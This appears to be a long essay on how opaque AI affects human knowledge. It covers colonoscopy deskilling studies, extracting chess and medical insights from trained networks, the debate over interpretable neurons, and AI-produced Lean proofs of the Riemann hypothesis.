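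Before the software was introduced, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the software was on.

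The fall was in ordinary adenomas. Doctors found the same number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, in both periods. They found six cancers before and eight after. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, an interview with the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique, treats the cancer figures as reassuring for patients, since large growths are easier to see. But only a very large change would show up in so few cases.

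Siddique also concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. The rates at the four centres, calculated from the study's figures, show where this idea comes from.

| Centre | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |

But each centre's rate before AI is based on only about 200 patients. A centre with an unusually high rate has probably had some luck, and its rate would tend to fall next time even if nobody's skill had changed. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility, which could explain why the best centre's rate fell furthest, but not why the average of all four fell.

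### Did the patients change?

A bigger problem is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. If the extra patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors had performed just as well. Adjusting for this is difficult because the reason for the colonoscopy is missing from the records in 37% of cases. The records also don't include how long the doctors spent looking.

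With the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the same centres had achieved without any software a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors had lost skill and that the software only partly made up for it. They add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups had lost skill in the same way. The figure is hard to interpret, though, because a change in patients could also have lowered the detection rates both with and without the software.

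*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, which compared 42 hospitals equipped with AI software with 97 control hospitals. Detection was higher with the software, whatever the doctor's skill level. Doctors at the control hospitals presumably weren't using it, so they couldn't have grown dependent on it. The result is therefore some evidence against the idea that AI merely repairs damage it has done to doctors' skills.

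Some critics accept the Polish result but object to the word "deskilling". In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors are reallocating their skill. With software to detect polyps, they may pay less attention to each frame and more to exposing the whole lining of the bowel. This would be harmless as long as hospitals made sure doctors could still cope without the software, for instance through regular practice with it switched off. The Polish study found no sign of a compensating gain, but it wasn't designed to find one. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

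### Three years in a Japanese hospital

Endoscopists at a Japanese centre did not get worse at detecting adenomas during a study in which half of the examination rooms had AI detection software. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed the centre from 2021 to 2023. They matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, with 2,356 in each group. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part.

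The researchers tracked each group of doctors with a running score. In a simple version with a target of 25%, a doctor gains 0.75 for each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma and loses 0.25 for each that doesn't. The score stays level on average if the doctor is exactly on target and rises if the doctor does better. Endoscopists who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving in the rooms without AI. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change there, although they too found more adenomas with the software.

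This resembles the result for Go openings, where the strongest players adopted the most from the machine. But the study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so the strong detectors might have improved anyway. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls the results reassuring but notes that they come from a single centre, that none of the doctors were beginners, and that the research team included developers of the software.

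A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a more serious objection. It points out that doctors in the Japanese study found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger when they worked without AI, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually hard to miss, with or without a marker, so the twofold difference may instead mean that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, despite the matching. If so, the whole comparison between rooms is unreliable, including where it favours the software.

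### A Norwegian trial that took the software away

A newer study has a better design for detecting a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Seven of the doctors were fairly inexperienced, having previously done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

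| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but they kept almost none of the gain afterwards once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. Without that adjustment, they appear to have kept over half of it, mostly because the three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start performed 299 of the group's 678 colonoscopies in the first phase and only 56 of 476 in the last. So the software helped them without teaching them much, as with the people in the food experiments who received an AI's recommendation. The experienced doctors neither gained nor lost significantly at any point.

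This is the best evidence so far against a large loss of skill, but the study could have missed a smaller one. The result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The study also doesn't count polyps under 5 mm. In Poland, detection of advanced adenomas held steady, so any real decline there was probably among smaller growths, some of which the Norwegian measure would exclude. The estimate for inexperienced doctors doesn't adjust for changes in their patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors find more polyps in such patients, which could hide a small loss of skill.

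Given all three studies, the Polish result looks more like a reason to investigate than an established effect. The Polish doctors had used the software for only about three months, and the Japanese doctors for up to three years. If dependence grew with exposure, it should have been easiest to see in Japan.

### Dependence on a tool and opacity of a tool

None of the colonoscopy studies varied how intelligible the software was, so they are evidence about dependence on machines rather than about opacity. A doctor can't follow how the network identifies a polyp, but can easily look at the marked spot and judge it. If the Polish doctors did become less vigilant, it was probably because the software was also scanning the screen for polyps. A program with fully readable rules that drew the same markers would probably have had the same effect.

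How people used the machines may matter more than whether they could understand them. A Go professional chooses a move alone during a game and finds out afterwards how good it was. Endoscopy software marks polyps while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor never learns which ones they would have missed without it. Software that showed what the doctor had overlooked only after they finished examining a stretch of bowel would work more like a Go player's analysis program, but it would also make the procedure longer for the patient.

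Budzyń and colleagues list explainable AI among the possible remedies for deskilling. To test it, a hospital could randomly assign endoscopists to software that only marks polyps or software that also shows which surface features led to each mark. After a year, it would switch off both programs and compare how many adenomas each group found unaided. The trial would also need a third group that used neither program, to show whether any difference between the first two came from one group learning or the other forgetting.

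## Attempts to extract new knowledge from trained models

Go players learned from their programs one position at a time, and had to work out for themselves why a move was good. Some interpretability researchers are instead trying to look inside a network for anything it has learned that people don't know, and then teach it to people. If they could do this routinely, opaque models might add more to shared knowledge than they take away.

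### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new knowledge from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. AlphaZero's network rates the possible moves in a position and estimates who is winning. A search then uses those ratings to explore lines of play and choose a move.

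When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The layer that Schut and colleagues mainly studied produces 16,384 of them. They assumed that a chess idea, such as gaining space, corresponds to a direction in these activations, given by one weight for each activation. To see how strongly a position shows the idea, you multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results.

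The researchers looked for directions that could explain AlphaZero's plans. For each position, they took the line of play AlphaZero preferred and several worse lines that its search had considered. They then computed the direction with the smallest total weight (ignoring signs) that scored the preferred line higher than the worse ones at every move. For plans that work by preventing something, the preferred line had to score lower instead. Keeping the total small pushes most of the weights to zero, which removes whatever isn't needed to tell the lines apart.

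Suppose a layer had only three activations, and the search had compared two lines:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After the first move | 3, 5, 2 | 3, 4, 2 |
| After the second move | 1, 6, 4 | 2, 4, 5 |

With weights of 0, 1, 0, the preferred line scores 5 and 6, and the rejected line scores 4 and 4. The other two activations aren't needed.

Schut and colleagues first checked the method on ideas that chess players already have names for. On new examples, the directions gave the right comparison 99% of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and 76% for quantities used by Stockfish, another chess program. Shifting the activations slightly along the direction for a strategic theme could also make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses these directions.

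### Choosing ideas that are new and teachable

The method finds far more directions than anyone could study. Many of them apply to only one position or represent something players already know, so Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three steps.

1. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero had presumably learned to handle these positions late in its training.
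2. They tested whether a weaker network could learn each idea. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the idea. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This step removed 97.6% of the directions.
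3. They tested whether each idea was new to people. They recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between top human players, and broke each set down into basic patterns. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns always reproduced it more accurately than the same number of human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining directions.

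Of every 1,000 directions that entered the last two steps, about 17 survived both.

The last step measures how rare an idea is in human games, but a rare idea is not necessarily unknown. Grandmasters may know it and avoid it because they think it is bad. In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke an opposing pawn into a weakening advance, which Schut and colleagues acknowledge players already do. More unusually, this lets AlphaZero give up its queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and keep developing its other pieces.

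### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving ideas to four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, which puts them among the best players in the world. Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four ideas, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the lines it had calculated, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

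| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

(The study gives percentages and the total number of puzzles each player saw, and the counts follow from those.)

All four players improved, from a combined 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the first player accounts for five of the eleven extra answers. The other three went from 13 out of 40 to 19, which could easily be luck.

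The study also had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have noticed in the first round that the natural move was usually wrong. When the researchers taught the weaker network, they dealt with this problem by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. If they had done the same with a second group of grandmasters, they could have told whether the players learned particular ideas or just got used to AlphaZero's style.

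The results for single ideas were mixed. One player solved none of the four puzzles on the bishop idea before the training and two of the four new ones after it. On another idea, which involved playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the training and missed it in another afterwards. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

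Nobody could put the ideas into words for the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues could only show how a new direction was related to those for familiar concepts, such as space and recapturing pieces. An idea that exists only as a set of AlphaZero's puzzles is hard to put in a textbook, and other players can't easily refute it. People can still learn it from the examples without a rule, as apprentices often do.

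### Telling a man's eye from a woman's

Researchers studying the eye have described what a network learned. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors couldn't do this and had no reason to think it was possible. Two years later, Yamashita and colleagues measured features such as the shape of the optic disc and the angles of the blood vessels, and found that several differed between men and women.

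In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari and colleagues, 2023), the researchers trained a network to recognise sex from photographs of the retina, studied pictures of what had influenced its answers, and listed 14 possible differences between male and female retinas. Nine of the 14 held up in a separate set of photographs, and five of those nine held up in another new set. In men, the blood vessels in one quarter of the retina were longer, had more branches and junctions, and covered a larger area, and the region around the optic disc was darker.

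They then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or a group of non-experts. Afterwards they did significantly better.

This study is more convincing than the chess study, although it is less ambitious. The right answer is the patient's actual sex, so the doctors couldn't score well just by imitating the network. The researchers also tested 14 stated hypotheses, and nine failed. The five that survived may be only a small part of what the network uses. Doctors don't need a retinal photograph to find out a patient's sex, so the study's value is in its method, which researchers could apply to a disease.

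### What judges see in a mugshot

The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan developed a similar procedure for studying human behaviour in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). They wanted to know what influences American judges when they decide whether to jail a defendant before trial.

1. They trained a network to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mugshot alone. It accounted for up to half of the variation in decisions that anyone could predict.
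2. They checked whether known factors explained this. Race and other demographic facts did not, and neither did traits that psychologists had already studied, such as how trustworthy a face looks.
3. They used a second network to generate realistic faces and alter them gradually, so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell.
4. They showed people pairs of these faces and asked them to describe the difference. Many said that one face looked better groomed.
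5. They had other people rate real mugshots for grooming. Defendants who looked well groomed were less likely to go to jail.

The researchers then repeated the search, this time for differences that grooming didn't explain, and people noticed that defendants with fuller faces were also less likely to go to jail.

The people in the fourth step put the pattern into words, which the chess researchers could not do. After that, the network was no longer needed, since anyone with mugshots and court records can test whether grooming matters. But the result is still a correlation. Defendants who look unkempt may differ in other ways that a judge notices, such as being homeless or intoxicated. To show that grooming itself sways judges, researchers would need an experiment that changed only the defendant's appearance.

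### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company, described a finding from Pleiades, a biological model developed by the company Prima Mente. According to GEN, a biotechnology trade magazine, Pleiades has 7 billion weights and was trained on 1.9 trillion small units of data about human DNA and the chemical marks on it. Its uses include detecting Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood.

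Goodfire examined how Pleiades did this and found that it relied mainly on fragment length. The researchers trained a much simpler model on fragment lengths alone, which had an AUC of 0.78. According to Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a page about its work in biology, a readable classifier built from this finding also worked on an independent group of patients. The company calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data and used for many tasks).

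Training the simpler model was a good way to check the finding. If fragment lengths alone can predict the disease, it doesn't matter much whether the researchers interpreted Pleiades correctly. Testing on independent patients helps rule out the possibility that the model is picking up differences in how clinics collect and store blood, which can affect fragment lengths.

An AUC of 0.78 is still well below what a diagnosis requires, and the result comes from a company's own report of a pilot study, which advertises the company's methods.

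The finding also doesn't show how Alzheimer's changes the fragments. Doctors could still use fragment length as a marker, but a drug developer would have to find the mechanism by experiment. Oh and Jin warn that an explanation describes only the model, and this applies even to a complete account of a network's internal circuits.

### Why researchers stopped reading neurons

All of these researchers were looking for something specific. They could find things they hadn't thought to look for if they could read a whole network part by part, but people disagree sharply about whether anyone can read a network that way.

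The obvious parts of a network to read are its neurons, the small units that each produce one activation. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would respond to one recognisable thing, but one in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the overlap of features that Gorton and Lewis think makes networks easy to fool.

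Suppose two neurons have to represent three features:

| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Ship | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If neuron A is at −0.5, the picture could show a car or a ship, so this neuron has no single meaning. You have to know the values of both neurons to tell which feature is present.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the features again. It learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each set of activations as a sum of a few of them, by minimising

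squared error in rebuilding the activations + λ × total amount of all the features used

where λ sets the price of using more features. In the example, if the neurons are at −0.5 and 0.87, the cheapest accurate description is one unit of "car". In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated how well people could interpret the parts of a small language model, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, and the median feature from a dictionary scored 12.

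Many researchers therefore gave up on neurons and studied dictionaries of features instead. But a dictionary is itself a model that only approximates the original network. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, add that even a perfect dictionary would not be enough, because features share the limited channel through which layers pass information. As a result, two features that never occur together can appear strongly connected. The connection does nothing useful, but a reader could mistake it for part of how the network works.

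### The case for reading neurons after all

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire was one of the researchers who first described this mixing, but now thinks they misread the evidence. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames faults in InceptionV1's design and weak research tools. When Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Smaller versions used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

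Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things developed step by step. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

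Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. This dependence weakens the claim. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two jobs. If any chain of associations counts as one job, the claim becomes hard to disprove.

Two later studies used stricter tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). These results are better evidence than a person's impression that a neuron makes sense, because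 a wrong description would fail the test. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that really do mix meanings.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron makes the model more likely to say "John" in response to both questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by the questions that activate it, this neuron would seem to mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

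Researchers also found that they usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a person could still read the fact from the model, but only by combining several of those concepts.

### What readable neurons leave unexplained

Tigges and colleagues also found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step with little effect on the model's predictions. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and found that the number of neurons left to interpret still grows with the size of the model. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high because the largest model has so many more neurons.

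*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, an earlier study of the image network AlexNet, found that combinations of neurons gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than single neurons did. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute this result to the network's design too. The study is therefore weak evidence about modern language models, but it shows that people can't assume neurons are readable in every network still in use.

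Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that features overlap in the channel between layers, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons. This compromise fits much of the evidence. If it is right, researchers could read most neurons individually but still have trouble working out how the neurons influence one another.

The strongest scepticism applies here. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on Cammarata's essay, includes two critical reactions. Christopher Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Potts is not hostile to the field; a year earlier he wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that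 its successes were multiplying fast.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata counts neurons whose function someone can name. A model's behaviour depends on how neurons interact, and a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs.

### Whether extraction is keeping up

People are adopting opaque models much faster than they are learning from them. Méndez Isla and colleagues found millions of papers that mention machine-learning methods, with deep learning growing fastest. By comparison, the cases above produced two facial cues, five differences between retinas, one possible marker of Alzheimer's disease, and some chess ideas that nobody can state. The gap is very large, even allowing for other successes, such as the theorem about knots, and for the many models in those papers that probably contain nothing new to science.

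Some of the largest research teams have also changed direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. The main reason Lindsey gives for the change is that the company needs help now detecting and investigating misbehaviour by its models. Fewer people will be working on the original goal, though this doesn't mean it is impossible.

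AI could speed up part of the work. The agents that wrote descriptions for Tigges and colleagues can study far more neurons than people can. Goodfire has published readable predictions for all 4.2 million genetic variants in ClinVar, a public database that records links between variants and disease. But finding a neuron that recognises the *Titanic* adds no new knowledge, and a readable reason for calling a variant harmful is still a hypothesis. Delavari and colleagues had to test their 14 ideas on two new sets of photographs to find out that nine were wrong or unproven. If agents produce millions of such ideas, researchers will have to decide which few thousand are worth testing on patients or in a laboratory.

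## Computer-checked proofs that mathematicians cannot follow

If a computer has checked every step of a proof, the theorem is true whether or not anyone can follow the argument, so any remaining complaint must be about understanding. When a hospital uses a network that nobody can explain, people worry both that its answers may be wrong and that nobody learns from them. Those two worries are harder to separate, because understanding a medical model is one way to find its mistakes.

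In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled two famous questions with computer-checked proofs. Researchers simplified one proof within days, but nobody can yet follow the other.

### What Lean checks

The mathematician Thomas Hales defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

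*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) traces the idea of computer-checked proof to a definition David Hilbert gave about a century ago. Under this definition, a proof is a list of statements, each of which must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "if A, then B". For example, if the list already contains "12 is divisible by 4" and "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even", you may add "12 is even". A computer can check this step by comparing the forms of the statements, without using the meaning of "even". Mathematicians' papers, by contrast, leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in.

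Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in full. A program called the kernel checks each step, and a shared library called Mathlib supplies definitions and theorems that people have already proved. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London warns in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that when an AI wrote the code, people need to do some tests before they rely on it. They come down to four questions:

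1. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the theorem people care about?
2. Does the code compile, which means that Lean can process it without errors?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Lean has had the kind of bug described in the fourth question, so people now run important proofs through several independently written checkers. Computers can help with all of these questions except the first, which needs someone who knows the mathematics.

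### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers. In that form, the hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input that makes the function zero has a real part of exactly one half.

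On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper to explain them. Only one file contained comments, according to Jay's (2026) Chinese technology report, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its library, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, based on set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that another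 checker got through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

The release also covers a wider family of functions, for which Alpöge had to supply the statements himself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. Two of them apply only to inputs with a real part above 0, and would be false if they also allowed a real part of 0. A reader could not have learned from a proof checker which version mathematicians had in mind.

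Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then called that number a joke a few days later. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages. According to a Taiwanese newspaper report, however, 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), he explained that he hadn't invented the larger number, but that such a long text was unfit to serve as a proof. He did not publish the written version or withdraw the result.

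On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems that was much shorter, at about 76,000 lines. It passed the same kinds of checks.

### What people can follow so far

Mathematicians already understand the overall plan of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into three stages.

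1. Take a certain sum over the prime numbers up to x. Show that it stays below a limit only slightly larger than the square root of x, throughout some very long stretches of numbers. (A stretch that starts at 10,000 would run to a million, and the proof needs stretches that start as far out as you like.)
2. Show that this would be impossible if the zeta function had a zero with a real part above one half.
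3. Use a known symmetry. Any zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image to the right of it, and the second stage has ruled those out.

The last two stages use methods that specialists understand well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, which applies a construction called a theta lift about √x times in a row.

The readable accounts do not prove this step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide, derives the hypothesis from a limit of this kind. It reduces that limit to thirteen further claims but does not fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation and also leaves the key bound unproved. So by early December, people could read how the hypothesis follows from the hard estimate, but not why the estimate is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026)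 quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### A result that people simplified within days

A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying all the choices takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, which is about a billion for 30 variables and a billion billion for 60. The hypothesis held that the number of steps must grow exponentially with n for every method.

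To refute it, someone has to find a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent grew like √n, for instance, going from 100 variables to 400 would raise it only from 10 to 20.

People could digest this refutation much faster than the Riemann proof. The use of AI and Lean doesn't explain the difference, because AI found the main ideas of the refutation and much of the Riemann proof, and Lean checked both. It may help that a faster method is enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, since people can try a method on a small example, whereas the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros and gives them nothing to run. But having a method to run can't fully explain the difference, because people can also run a neural network, and Nesterov points out that nobody can say from its numbers how it tells a cat from a dog.

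The amount of background knowledge probably matters more. Many computer scientists work on problems like 3-SAT. By contrast, the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio (reported in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Even Alpöge admits to little mastery of one of the main theories involved. Very few people can judge which parts of such an argument are essential.

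The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the Riemann proof was only two weeks old in early December. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

The geometer William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem, but that they still wanted a proof a person could understand.

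Someone who holds Thurston's view can still call the Riemann hypothesis proved. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and propose that a proof must be something people can share and understand. Duede had earlier defended taking ideas from an opaque network as long as scientists justify them separately, but in the Riemann case people can't follow the justification either.

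De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof normally gives you a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because you could in principle check it yourself. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, has a similar worry about OpenAI's results. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he believes claims people have verified in Lean, but regards doing so as basically an appeal to authority. He won't say he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

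This difference is real but smaller than it seems. Anyone with a large enough computer can run the checkers, so they have to trust only the software, not Alpöge or Anthropic. Readers of ordinary papers also rely on other people, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, because mathematicians constantly use results from areas they don't know well.

Readable proofs can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months studying it. Within hours, according to Torres, readers were telling Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. It has since retracted three of the papers, none of which included Lean code, because of a sign error.

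De Toffoli and Duede's definition also has the odd consequence that Alpöge's code would become a proof if someone published a clear explanation of it next year, even if the code itself stayed the same. It seems simpler to say that the hypothesis is proved and that people don't yet understand why it is true.

### Leaving the explanation for later

Many mathematicians accept the result and treat explanation as the next job. The Lean and Mathlib communities say at the end of their certification that they look forward to work explaining the new ideas. McBurnett describes a lecture in which Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for what he calls digesting proofs, which includes explaining them and finding the right proof to replace the first one. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler, and suspects it is so long partly because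 mathematicians still lack the right definitions.

AI can do some of this work. According to a post shared by the mathematics account theHigherGeometer (2026), most of OpenAI's October papers are hard to read even for experts, but Claude produced a better-written version of one when asked. Rubinstein also wrote his guide with the help of three AI systems.

A written explanation may describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found this in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so checking it did not rule out mistakes in the written proof. Post-hoc explanations of neural networks can be similarly unfaithful. But mathematicians, unlike doctors, can translate the written argument into Lean and check that as well. If it passes, it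 doesn't matter how the original proof worked.

### Comparing proofs with programs

Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on how people understand computer programs, suggests that how easy a version of a proof is to understand depends largely on its size. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) proposes measuring a proof's length relative to a shared library. If a proof repeats the same 1,000-line argument 50 times, stating it once and referring to it 50 times cuts 50,000 lines to 1,050. If the argument is already in the library, only the 50 references remain.

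The Riemann proof is a good test of this idea. Jay reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the original code, while the rest builds the tools for it, many of which Mathlib lacked. By Letovsky's measure, adding all those tools to Mathlib would shorten the proof to about 1.1 million lines without changing the argument. Volunteers who tried deleting unused code could remove only about 8%, so most of the excess was in code that the proof used. Sernau's team had to rewrite that code to get the proof down to 76,000 lines.

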